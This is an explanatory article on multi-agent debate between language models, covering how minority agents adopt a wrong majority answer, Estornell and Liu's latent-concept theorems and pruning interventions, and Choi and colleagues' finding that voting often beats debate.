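# Majority Pressure in Debates Between Language Models: When Minority Agents Adopt a Wrong Consensus

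## How multi-agent debate works and what can happen to a minority answer

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, see one another's answers, and revise their own over one or more rounds. Each participant is called an agent, and the agents can be different models or copies of the same one. Developers hope that agents will catch one another's mistakes, making the group more accurate than a single model. A majority vote usually decides the final answer.

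The exchange can also spread a mistake. If most of the agents begin with the same wrong answer and one or two begin with the right one, the agents that were right often switch after reading the others, and the group finishes unanimous and wrong. By 2024, researchers were using "tyranny of the majority" for the tendency of agents in these debates to adopt the most common answer because it is common, whether or not it is correct. Alexis de Tocqueville had made the phrase familiar in *Democracy in America* (1835), and John Stuart Mill took it up in *On Liberty* (1859). Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, call it "blind conformity" when a minority drops its own reasoning to match the majority. A debate becomes an echo chamber when similar answers reinforce one another, so that further rounds increase agreement without correcting the mistake.

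Following the majority is often sensible, because when most agents are right, it tends to move the mistaken ones toward the correct answer. How strongly agents follow the majority therefore matters less than when they do it and how it changes the vote.

### The procedure

The standard form of debate comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They ran most of their tests with three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds. The procedure has four steps:

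1. Each agent receives the question alone and writes an answer with its reasoning.
2. Each agent then receives the full responses of the other agents, with a request to use them as additional information or advice.
3. Each agent writes an updated answer. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
4. If the agents still disagree at the end, the most common answer wins.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, call the independent answers round 0 (Du and colleagues count them as round 1) and write the revision step as a formula:

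gᵢ(t) ~ lᵢ( P( q, oᵢ(t), gᵢ(t−1) ) )

Here gᵢ(t) is the response of agent i in round t, lᵢ is the model behind that agent, and P is the debate prompt. The prompt contains the question q, the other agents' responses oᵢ(t) from the previous round, and the agent's own previous response. The sign "~" means that the model draws its response at random from a range of possible ones, so an agent may change its answer by chance, without influence from other agents. Measuring how often that happens requires a no-peer control, in which the agent answers again without seeing any other agent's answer.

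Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that most systems end a debate with a majority vote, a judge or a consensus rule, and that nearly all of them stop after a set number of rounds. The word "debate" also refers to an older proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), in which two agents compete in a zero-sum game to convince a human judge. The agents in multi-agent debate instead revise their answers toward a shared one.

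A transcript from Du and colleagues shows the procedure working as intended. The agents had to count the gems in a treasure chest holding 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent first answered 225, and the other gave the correct total, 595. After the first exchange, the mistaken agent corrected its ruby count but still miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. After the second, it answered 595.

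Debate improves accuracy in published results, but part of the gain over a single agent comes from voting. In the conference version, under the same title, Du, Li and colleagues (2024) report that a single agent solved 77% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Three agents that voted without debating solved 81%, and three that debated solved 85%, so voting alone accounted for half of the improvement. The remaining four points are uncertain because the reported margins were 3.9 points for the vote and 3.5 for debate. On arithmetic, debate produced a larger gain over voting, from 75.0% to 81.8%. Comparing a vote over the round 0 answers with a vote over the final answers isolates the effect of debate.

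Du and colleagues also noticed that the agents were relatively "agreeable" and readily reached consensus, which they suggested might result from training on instructions and human feedback. The agents took longer to converge when the prompt offered the other responses as "additional advice" than when it asked for an update "based off" the others' opinion, and the slower debates ended in better answers.

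In the first version of their paper, Du and colleagues warned that debates typically converged on one answer that was "not necessarily correct", and that the models would nonetheless affirm it confidently. In one of their transcripts, an agent reaches the correct answer and then abandons it. Two agents had to work out how many toys an hour a fifth factory worker makes, which is 18. They first answered 22 and 2, then 7 and 18 after one exchange. After another exchange, both answered 3.6, because they had set up the correct equation, 12 + 8 + x = 38, but then written x as 18/5. With only two agents there was no majority to follow, so an agent can lose a correct answer without majority pressure.

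### Four transitions and two rates

Wynn and colleagues distinguish four transitions in an agent's answer from one round to the next: correct to wrong, wrong to correct, correct to correct, and wrong to wrong. Switching from one wrong answer to another counts as wrong to wrong, so the score can stay the same even when many answers change.

A correct-to-wrong change does not by itself show that the majority had any influence, as the toy problem makes plain. Harmful conformity is narrower. It is a change from a correct minority answer to the wrong majority answer. Its counterpart, beneficial correction, is a change from a wrong minority answer to the correct majority answer. Each has a rate:

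harmful conformity rate = (correct minority answers that change to the wrong majority answer) ÷ (all correct minority answers facing a wrong majority)

beneficial correction rate = (wrong minority answers that change to the correct majority answer) ÷ (all wrong minority answers facing a correct majority)

The denominators matter because the two situations rarely come up equally often. Suppose five agents split three to two between a right and a wrong answer on each of 100 questions, and the majority is right on 70 of them. The minority agents then hold 140 wrong answers and 60 correct ones. If they give way half the time, regardless of who is right, debate produces 70 beneficial corrections and 30 cases of harmful conformity, and the share of individual answers that are correct rises from 54% to 62%. Corrections outnumber harmful changes only because more of the minority answers were wrong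 to begin with. Minority agents abandon wrong and correct answers at the same 50% rate, so they have shown no ability to tell a good answer from a bad one, and the majority vote is still right on the same 70 questions.

If the agents were weighing the arguments well, the beneficial correction rate should come out clearly above the harmful conformity rate.

### Preserving, amplifying and correcting an error

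Debate can affect individual answers and the outcome of the vote very differently, as two small cases show. In both, five agents are split between the right answer and the same wrong answer.

Suppose three agents start with the same wrong answer and two with the right one, and both correct agents switch during the debate. The harmful conformity rate is 100%, but the debate has not changed the group's answer, because the majority was already wrong. Anyone who uses the result is still worse off, because a three-to-two split would have given them a reason to check the answer, and the unanimous vote makes checking seem unnecessary.

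If three of five agents start out right, and one of them switches to the wrong answer held by the other two, the majority vote changes from right to wrong. The debate has then created a group error by amplifying a mistake that only a minority had made. When a wrong vote turns right, the debate has corrected an error.

| Round 0 | Final round | Vote before debate | Vote after debate | Effect on the error |
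|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 3 wrong | 0 right, 5 wrong | wrong | wrong | preserved |
| 3 right, 2 wrong | 2 right, 3 wrong | right | wrong | amplified |
| 2 right, 3 wrong | 3 right, 2 wrong | wrong | right | corrected |

The change in the vote's accuracy over a set of questions equals the number of errors corrected minus the number amplified, divided by the number of questions. Preserved errors do not affect this change, however many agents switched answers during the debate.

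An agent that joins the most common answer adds to that answer's lead, so this kind of conformity cannot change the result of the vote. This makes it harder to attribute a fall in accuracy to majority pressure. In the amplified case, the agent that switched left a correct majority. It did not face a majority against it, because an agent reads only its peers' answers, and in a three-to-two split each member of the larger side sees two peers who agree and two who disagree. The agent could have switched because of a plausible bad argument or by chance. Once the vote has tipped, however, the two agents that are still right each see three peers who disagree and one who agrees, and this majority pressure may lead them to switch in another round.

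Examples of correction are easiest to find where the wrong agents disagree with one another. Du and colleagues show three agents that first calculated 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26 as 236, −214 and 210, then all changed to the correct answer, 160. In another example, three agents gave different answers to a multiple-choice question about the faces of a cube, and the two wrong agents adopted the correct agent's answer. Neither group began with a majority for the same wrong answer. These are selected illustrations and do not show how often such corrections occur, but they do show that a debate can reach an answer that no vote over the opening answers would have produced.

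### Why a majority is usually worth following

The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The theorem, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jury Theorems*, concerns a choice between two options by majority vote and assumes that voters are independent and competent. Independence means that one voter's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. Competence means that each voter has the same chance p of being right, and that p is above one half. Under these conditions, a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. If p is below one half, each added pair of voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

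For five voters, the chance that at least three are right is

10p³(1−p)² + 5p⁴(1−p) + p⁵

If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68.3% of the time, about eight points more than a single voter. If each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 31.7% of the time, about eight points less than a single voter.

A model's average score can conceal which case applies. A model that is right on 60% of a test may be nearly always right on some questions and usually wrong on others, and on the difficult ones a vote among its copies will tend to pick the wrong answer. (With more than two options the arithmetic is kinder, because a right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong ones scatter.)

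Independence is the harder condition to meet. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated" in human groups and prove a more modest theorem instead, in which large groups do better than small ones but are still fallible. Copies of one model also fall short of independence because they tend to make the same mistakes on the same questions, so five votes may be little more reliable than one. If five agents were each right 60% of the time and always erred together, their majority would also be right 60% of the time.

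Debate then removes whatever independence the agents' answers had. In round 0, no agent has seen another's answer. By the final round, every agent has read the others' answers. If the minority simply switched to the most common answer, a five-to-zero vote is no stronger evidence that the answer is correct than the original three-to-two vote.

### Asch's lines

Many experiments on majority pressure in language models copy a design that the psychologist Solomon Asch used on people. In his 1956 study, college students in a group took turns saying aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. All but one of the students were working for Asch. On 12 of the 18 trials, these confederates all gave the same wrong answer, and the real subject, seated near the end, answered after hearing most of them.

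The task was easy enough that people who did it alone made errors less than 1% of the time. The 123 subjects who faced a unanimous majority erred in its direction on about 37% of the critical trials, though roughly a quarter of them never gave way. In a variation Asch described in 1955, one confederate gave the right answer, and subjects made only about a quarter as many errors.

Asch's design is easy to apply to language models because an experimenter can write the other agents' answers into the prompt and decide how many are wrong. The experiment also needs a control in which the agent answers alone, since Asch could attribute errors to the group only because he knew how people judged the lines without it. Unlike Asch's confederates, who gave no reasons, debating agents usually give an argument with each answer. An agent that switches may therefore be responding to the argument or to the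 number of agents behind it, and the transcript often doesn't show which.

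## Twelve models shown a chosen majority

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, used the phrase "tyranny of the majority" for the effect in which similar answers from many agents outweigh dissenting responses and even the question. They derived the effect from a mathematical model of debate, then looked for it by choosing a majority themselves and showing it to language models. In their version of debate, every agent reads all the responses from the previous round, including its own, and the debate ends early if the agents agree.

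### Latent concepts

The derivation assumes that people and models have something in mind before they choose their words. This latent concept is an unobserved idea or state of affairs from which both a question and its answer arise. One of Estornell and Liu's examples comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with accompanying passages. The question is whether Abraham Lincoln wrote the letter in the film *Saving Private Ryan*, and the correct answer is yes. The latent concept is the scene in which a group of soldiers hears the Bixby letter, which Lincoln wrote. Someone who has that scene in mind can produce both the question and the answer, while a model has to infer from the question which concepts probably lie behind it and answer accordingly.

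Xie and colleagues used the same idea in 2021 to explain in-context learning, in which a model handles a new task after seeing a few solved examples in its prompt. Concepts that the examples share become more likely to shape the model's answer. Estornell and Liu propose that the other agents' responses work like those examples.

Their Lemma 4.2 expresses this as a formula:

P(next answer | question, responses) ∝ Σ_θ P(next answer | θ) · P(question | θ) · P(θ) · ∏ⱼ P(responseⱼ | θ)

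Here θ is a concept, the sum runs over all concepts, and "∝" means "is proportional to". Every probability is the answering agent's own. Without the final product, the formula gives the agent's answer with no peers. The product has one factor for each response in the prompt and gives more weight to concepts that fit those responses.

Suppose that only two concepts matter, a true one and a false one, and that each always leads to its own answer. Before reading anything, an agent favours the true concept 4 to 1. Each correct peer response doubles those odds and each wrong one halves them, so the odds become

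4 × 2^(right peers − wrong peers)

| Right peers | Wrong peers | Odds for the true concept | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 10 | 1 to 128 | 0.8% |

(The example leaves out the agent's own earlier response, which the lemma would count as one more factor.)

The confidence an agent needs to resist a majority grows exponentially with the majority's lead. An agent facing a net majority of ten would have to start at odds of 1,024 to 1 in favor of its own answer to remain at even odds.

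The factors can differ between responses. A response containing a clear proof might shift the odds by a factor of 16, enough to cancel four wrong responses that each shift them by a factor of 2. An agent that follows this formula is weighing evidence, and it may join a majority without any special deference to majorities. The formula also does not depend on who gave a response, so it predicts the same effect from text repeated with no speaker.

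### Copies counted as fresh evidence

Multiplying the factors is correct only if each response provides independent evidence. The probability of seeing two responses under a given concept is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. If the second response is a verbatim copy of the first, it is certain to appear given the first, whichever concept is true, so its factor should be 1 and the odds should not change.

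If the agent has one right peer and five wrong ones, and four of the five wrong responses are copies of the fifth, the correct odds are 4 × 2 ÷ 2, or 4 to 1 in favour of the truth. The lemma still gives 1 to 4, because it counts the copies as independent evidence.

The one assumption Estornell and Liu state for the lemma is that, once the concept is fixed, an agent's next response depends on neither the question nor the responses it has read. Their proof also splits the responses in the prompt into separate factors, which requires those responses to be independent of one another given the concept. They do not list this independence as an assumption, and it is less plausible in a debate, because agents with similar training tend to make the same mistakes and, after the first exchange, every response draws on the same earlier ones.

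Engineers know this problem from sensor networks, where an estimate can return to the device that produced it, which then counts its own observation twice (Bara 2026, *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*). Bara also tested the effect of repeated evidence using reports written by a language model. The experiment kept the source fixed, increased the number of reports drawn from it from 1 to 32, and combined them with a rule that assumed they were independent. The range of values the rule gave contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32.

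Most real cases fall between pure copying and independent evidence. If the reports' errors are normally distributed with the same variance and correlation ρ, k reports carry as much information as k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. When ρ is 0.5, five reports are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more can never raise the total above 2.

The lemma describes an idealised agent, and real models differ in how they treat copies. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, told models exactly how a set of reports depended on one another and asked for a probability. When the reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct probability. When the reports only repeated their source and so had to agree, telling Claude Haiku 5.5 to count each source once moved its answers closer to the correct probability,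 which suggests it had been overcounting the repeats.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested other models on a similar problem with less explicit information, asking them to judge false news claims about invented people. Phi4 and Llama 3.2 accepted far more of the claims when the number of reports rose from one to three, though acceptance did not rise steadily after that. A note explaining that the copies shared one source made no significant difference to these two models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro took it into account. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) found that splitting the same content into separate records in a prompt increased its influence by 10 to 33 percentage points.

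These tests, which were not debates, suggest that overcounting depends on the model and on the information it has about its sources. Estornell and Liu's debate prompt labels the responses "Model 1", "Model 2" and so on, but does not indicate which agents are copies of one another.

### Many copies and many similar answers

Estornell and Liu use the lemma to prove theorems about what happens when agents, or their answers, are alike.

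Theorem 5.1 concerns a homogeneous team, in which every agent has the same parameters. As the number of agents approaches infinity, the probability that the same concept best accounts for the responses in two consecutive rounds approaches 1.

The published proof shows that all the agents settle on the same concept within a round, because the product over responses eventually outweighs the agents' prior beliefs. Extending this result to the next round takes one more step. If the agents now answer according to that concept, and no other concept produces the same pattern of responses, their new responses will on average fit it better than any other, so it keeps its lead.

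The worked example shows why the number of agents matters so much. In it, 100 copies split 60 to 40 in favour of the wrong answer, and an agent with 4-to-1 odds for the truth reads all 100 responses. Its odds become about 262,000 to 1 against the truth. If five agents split three to two, which is the same percentage split, it would still favour the truth 2 to 1. If the 60 had been right, its odds would have become about 4 million to 1 in favour of the truth. The theorem predicts that the debate will stop changing, and it can stop at the correct answer.

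Theorem 5.2 drops the requirement that the agents be identical. It assumes that at least m of the responses have the same most likely concept, as judged by the agent reading them. As m approaches infinity, the relative probabilities of that agent's possible answers depend only on this shared concept, not on the question or the minority responses.

The proof compares the shared concept with each rival. Each additional copy multiplies the rival's relative weight by a number below 1, so the weight approaches zero as copies are added. If that number is one half, five copies reduce the weight to 1/32 of its original value and ten reduce it to 1/1,024. The proof is narrower than the phrase "tyranny of the majority" suggests, because it assumes that the m responses are exact duplicates and that their number grows while the number of other responses stays fixed. In a team that grows with its proportions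 unchanged, the number of minority responses also grows.

Neither theorem implies that the favoured answer is wrong, since a thousand correct responses would outweigh a mistaken one in the same way. Both are also limiting results, and real debates usually involve only a handful of agents. The strength of the effect with five or six agents depends on the size of the factors, which the theorems don't specify. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) takes another approach, using models from the physics of social behaviour to predict an abrupt shift to collective bias once conformity passes a threshold. That threshold depends on the agents' initial bias and the randomness of their answers.

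The lemma is also hard to test directly because nobody can observe the concepts. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (Kim and Torr, 2025), which uses the same framework to explain why leading questions distort a single model's answers, points out that the concepts need not be identifiable or meaningful to people. They exist in the theory only through their effect on what the model writes. When an agent follows the majority, an experimenter can always describe the result as a shift between concepts, so the result supports the general prediction but does not show that this mechanism produced it.

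### Shared misconceptions

Theorem 5.4 states that the more agents share a misconception, the lower the expected average accuracy of all agents in the final round. By Estornell and Liu's definition, a model has a misconception about a true concept if it favours some false concept over the true one as the explanation for more than half the questions that the true one generates. Agents share a misconception when they favour the same false concept.

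One example is a question about "Take Me Home, Country Roads", a song about West Virginia. The models linked the song to West Virginia but confused that state with Virginia, so each gave the wrong answer. Exchanging responses could not help much, because every agent accepted the others' mistake.

To prove the theorem, Estornell and Liu represent a misconception as an extra message in the agent's prompt that always supports the false concept. In the worked example, this message would lower the agent's odds from 4:1 to 2:1 before it read any peer's response. When several agents share the misconception, each is more likely to produce a response that reinforces it in the others. Estornell and Liu argue that answers in line with the false concept therefore become more likely as more agents share it, and they treat the fall in accuracy as a consequence.

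The result is less surprising than it may sound, because it rests on the assumption that the agents lean toward a falsehood. It also concerns the average accuracy of individual agents, which can fall without changing the majority vote.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

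Models may make the same mistake because they were trained on the same falsehoods, or because the wrong option looks plausible to almost anyone. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to share an error when they were right. Whatever the cause, an agent that makes the mistake is likely to debate peers that have made it too.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a related study of forecasting, compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. The correlations run from 0.74 to 0.82, and the paper offers overlapping training data as one explanation. Part of the correlation arises because the paper defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

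Estornell and Liu warn that adding more models is unlikely to remove a shared misconception. The arithmetic of voting supports them. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* gives a formula for the variance of the share of N agents that are right, when each is right with probability p and the average correlation between them is ρ. As *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) has it, the variance is

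(p(1 − p) ÷ N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If agents are each right 60% of the time and are independent, the standard deviation of the share that is right is 20 percentage points for six agents and shrinks toward zero as the team grows. With a correlation of 0.5 between agents, it is 37 points for six agents and never falls below 35, so even an enormous team would often have a wrong majority.

### Forcing the majority

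Estornell and Liu tested whether models follow a majority in practice, using debates of 12 models in which each model read 11 responses. They instructed m of the responding models to give a target answer and the rest to give a different one, and they asked again whenever a model failed to give the target. They then measured how often a model that had read the 11 responses gave the target answer.

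The test covered four sets of questions. The target was "Yes" on BoolQ and option A on the high-school subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On arithmetic problems it was the correct answer minus 30, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common falsehoods, it was a false answer. The main text describes the targets as random, but the supplement gives this fixed list.

The more responses gave the target answer, the more likely the models were to repeat it. Estornell and Liu plot these curves without giving numerical values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The models are also from an earlier generation, and newer ones may respond differently. The main text lists GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, while according to the supplement, the prepared responses came from GPT-3.5, Llama-2 and Flan-T5.

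The result also does not measure harmful conformity. The debate prompt attributes the responses to "several other models" and marks none of them as the agent's own. The agent may therefore have no earlier answer to defend, so the test shows how readily it adopts an answer but not how readily it abandons a correct one. The targets "yes" and option A are also sometimes correct, and the target was always false only on the arithmetic problems and TruthfulQA.

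Estornell and Liu asked the models to justify the target answer briefly, so eight target responses came with eight justifications. The test therefore also cannot separate the effect of the number of responses from the effect of their arguments. They don't describe a control without peer responses for this test either, so it is unclear how often the model would have given the target answer on its own.

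In a second analysis, Estornell and Liu used ordinary debates to test whether similarity among the round 0 responses made debate less useful. On BoolQ, MMLU and TruthfulQA, debate's gain over a single model shrank as the responses became more alike. They regard this as confirming Theorems 5.1 and 5.2. A simpler possibility is that agents give similar answers to easy questions, and debate cannot improve much on answers that are already right.

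### Three ways to weaken the pull

Estornell and Liu propose three changes to the debate, each of which alters the responses that agents read before the next round.

Diversity pruning keeps a fixed number of responses, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible. Ideally the method would compare the concepts behind the responses, but nobody can observe those, so it compares sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. In the forced-majority test, keeping five of the 11 responses reduced the tendency to repeat the target answer.

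Diversity pruning can help or hurt the agent in the worked example. With one right peer and five wrong ones, the agent favoured the false concept 4 to 1. If pruning keeps one response of each kind, the agent returns to favouring the truth 4 to 1. If five peers are right and one is wrong, the agent would favour the truth 64 to 1 after reading all six responses, and the same pruning lowers those odds to 4 to 1. Estornell and Liu's proof that diversity pruning helps assumes that at least half the agents share a misconception, and someone running a debate usually can't know whether they do.

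Pruning also assumes that similar responses repeat the same evidence. Bara proves that no method that uses only the reports can generally distinguish repetition from independent confirmation. In one of his tests, a program grouped reports by similarity to estimate how many sources they came from. Changing how the reports were written altered its count by 1.425 groups on average, while a fourfold change in the actual number of sources altered it by 0.040. Discarding agreement can also reduce accuracy. When the reports' errors really were independent in Shao and colleagues' tests, the instruction to count each source once made the probabilities given by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate because both models followed it.

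Quality pruning keeps the responses most similar to the question, as measured by embeddings. This can remove irrelevant material, but a false answer may resemble the question as closely as a true one. *Misconception refutation* edits the responses, and is the only one of the three methods that checks whether the reasoning is sound. A model lists the errors in a response, suggests fixes, and then writes a corrected version with as few changes as possible.

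Estornell and Liu tested the full combination with six agents and ten rounds. They pruned for quality, then for diversity, and then corrected what remained. The table shows selected results for homogeneous teams.

| Model and questions | Single model | Plain debate | All three interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 73% | 74% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 53% | 88% | 93% |
| Llama-3, arithmetic | 25% | 33% | 48% |
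| Llama-3, BoolQ | 76% | 78% | 78% |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 13% | 19% | 18% |

GPT-3.5 gained five points over plain debate on MMLU, which is larger than the reported margins of about 1.5 points on each score. Llama-3 gained nothing on BoolQ, and Mistral scored slightly lower on arithmetic. The combined result for Llama-2 on BoolQ is reported inconsistently, as 73% in one table and 70% in another.

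Estornell and Liu tested each intervention alone, and the results make it harder to credit the gains to a weaker majority. Diversity pruning, the method aimed most directly at repeated answers, did worse than plain debate on MMLU. GPT-3.5 fell from 74% to 72%, and Mistral from 65% to 58%. On arithmetic, misconception refutation alone brought GPT-3.5 to 92% and Llama-3 to 49%, about as high as all three methods together, so most of the improvement there seems to come from checking the work. Estornell and Liu say that the interventions complement one another and that some can do harm alone, since diversity pruning without a prior filter may keep a response simply because it is unusual.

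They acknowledge two further limitations. Embeddings are a poor substitute for concepts on arithmetic questions, where two calculations can look alike as text even if the reasoning differs. The interventions also take longer to run, mainly because refutation prompts the models several more times. Plain debate was not given the same additional computation, so some of the interventions' advantage may come from the extra computation.

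Despite these warnings about majorities, plain debate scored higher than a single model in 15 of 16 comparisons across four models and four sets of questions, although several of the differences were small. The exception was Mistral on MMLU, where the single model scored 66% and debate scored 65%. Estornell and Liu did not compare those debates with a vote over the round 0 answers, so their scores cannot show how much the agents gained from reading one another.

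## Five agents that vote with and without debate

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested how much debate adds to a vote by comparing a vote on the agents' round 0 answers, given before any debate, with votes taken after two, three or five rounds of debate. On average, the vote before debate was more accurate.

Their main teams consisted of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or five copies of Llama 3.1-8B. In the standard version of the debate, every agent read all the responses from the previous round, including its own. The seven benchmarks were:

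- 100 arithmetic problems of the form a + b × c + d − e ÷ f
- 300 grade-school word problems from GSM8K
- 272 questions on professional medicine and 126 on formal logic, both from MMLU
- 300 passages from HellaSwag, where the agent picks the best continuation
- 300 questions from CommonsenseQA
- 300 pairs of texts from HH-RLHF, where the agent picks the more helpful and less harmful one

The average scores, in percent, were:

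| Model | One agent | Vote before debate | Vote after 2 rounds | Vote after 3 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.05 | 76.91 | 73.77 | 71.12 | 70.50 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.03 | 72.42 | 69.29 | 67.88 | 67.61 |

Voting raised both models' scores well above those of a single agent, but debate then reduced the gain. After three rounds of debate, the Qwen team scored lower than a single Qwen agent.

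### Where debate won

The averages hide large differences between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Qwen, before | Qwen, 2 rounds | Qwen, 5 rounds | Llama, before | Llama, 2 rounds | Llama, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 88.7 | 83.3 | 87.3 | 79.3 | 78.0 |
| Medicine | 79.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 78.7 | 74.6 |
| Formal logic | 54.0 | 55.6 | 47.6 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 50.0 |
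| HellaSwag | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.3 | 67.7 | 63.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.0 | 85.7 | 84.3 | 78.0 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 48.7 | 49.7 | 50.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 | 52.7 |

With Qwen, two rounds of debate beat the earlier vote on four benchmarks and tied on HellaSwag. The margins were small: eight questions on CommonsenseQA, three each on medicine and HH-RLHF, and two on formal logic. The formal logic result is especially uncertain because Choi and colleagues report the two-round score as 55.6% in one table and 52.4% in another, and the lower figure would put debate behind the vote. With Llama, debate won only on formal logic, by one question, and on HH-RLHF, by eight. On HH-RLHF the agents choose between two texts, so guessing would score about 50%.

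Arithmetic accounts for all of Qwen's deficit after two rounds of debate. Without arithmetic, Qwen's vote averages 73.2% before debate and 73.4% after. Llama's deficit is more general. Its average without arithmetic still falls from 69.7% to 67.2%, and it also did worse on medicine and commonsense questions.

Larger models showed smaller changes. The accuracy of three GPT-4 agents went from 99.7% to 98.3% on arithmetic after three rounds, and from 87.2% to 87.8% on CommonsenseQA. In the standard debate, five copies of Qwen2.5-32B stayed within one percentage point of their earlier vote's accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag. Choi and colleagues also gave copies of the 7B model different roles, such as doctor, lawyer and mathematician. After two rounds, debate between these agents raised the accuracy of the vote on medicine from 82.4% to 84.2% but lowered it on GSM8K from 93.7% to 80.3%. All of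 these models date from 2023 or 2024.

The comparison between debate and voting depends on how a program reads the answers. Du and colleagues found that debate beat voting on grade-school mathematics. Debate also won on GSM8K, 75.3% to 67.0%, when Choi and colleagues applied that study's method for reading answers to their own Qwen teams. When they then told each agent to end with its answer in a fixed format, voting won, 94.0% to 88.7%. The older method had marked some correct responses wrong because it failed to find the answer in the text. Some of the benefit that earlier experiments credited to debate may therefore have come from agents writing answers that were easier for a program to read. Choi and colleagues tested this on one benchmark and did not rescore the original transcripts.

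### Agents that only count answers

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which each agent holds a count for every possible answer. The agent's belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total count, which is also the probability that the agent gives it. In each round, the agent looks at the previous responses, including its own, and adds one to an answer's count each time that answer appears. This is a Dirichlet-compound-multinomial model, in which the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the counts, then draws its answer from those probabilities.

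Suppose there are two possible answers, and each of five agents starts with a count of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for the wrong one. Each agent's belief in the correct answer is 3/5, or 0.6. If the round 0 responses contain two correct answers and three wrong ones, the counts become 5 and 5, and the belief falls to 0.5. If the responses contain four correct answers and one wrong one, the counts become 7 and 3, and the belief rises to 0.7.

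| Correct answers among the five | Probability | New belief in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 |

The average of the possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.6. Each response has a 0.6 chance of being correct, so on average three of the five are correct, and (3 + 3) ÷ (5 + 5) is still 0.6.

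A martingale is a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value equals the current value, whatever has happened so far. A gambler's money in a series of fair bets is an example. The value has no tendency to return to its starting point, so if an unlucky first round lowers the belief to 0.5, its expected value after the next round is also 0.5.

Theorem 2 in *Debate or Vote* gives a condition under which the belief is a martingale:

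(1 ÷ |N(i)|) × Σⱼ pⱼ(t−1) = pᵢ(t−1)

Here pᵢ(t−1) is agent i's belief in the correct answer after the previous round, and the sum runs over N(i), the set of agents whose responses agent i reads, including itself. An agent's belief must equal the average belief of the agents in this set.

Identical agents that all read one another meet the condition because they start with the same counts and add the same answers in every round. The condition can fail when agents read only some of their peers, because their counts then diverge. Choi and colleagues tested this second kind of debate on formal logic by running the next round five times from the same point. In six comparisons, average accuracy after the round stayed within 2.3 percentage points of accuracy before it, so the martingale was a fair approximation in this test.

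The condition also fails for an agent weaker than its peers. If an agent with a belief of 0.2 reads four others with beliefs of 0.7, the average of all five is 0.6, so its belief should rise and theirs should fall. If all agents have equal total counts and read one another, the team's average belief still has no tendency to rise or fall.

Counting changes an agent's beliefs less than the form of influence Estornell and Liu described. In their lemma, each response multiplies the odds, so five wrong answers that each halve the odds would reduce a belief of 0.6 to about 0.04. Adding five wrong answers to the counts reduces it to 0.3. Both calculations treat answers from copies as new evidence, but in the counting model a copy has the same beliefs as the agent reading it, so its answer is only another random draw from those beliefs.

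The model is neutral because it assumes that each agent's answer adds one to the count, whether the answer is right or wrong and whatever the reasoning behind it. The theorem therefore shows that debate cannot raise expected accuracy if agents only count answers, but it cannot show that language models behave this way.

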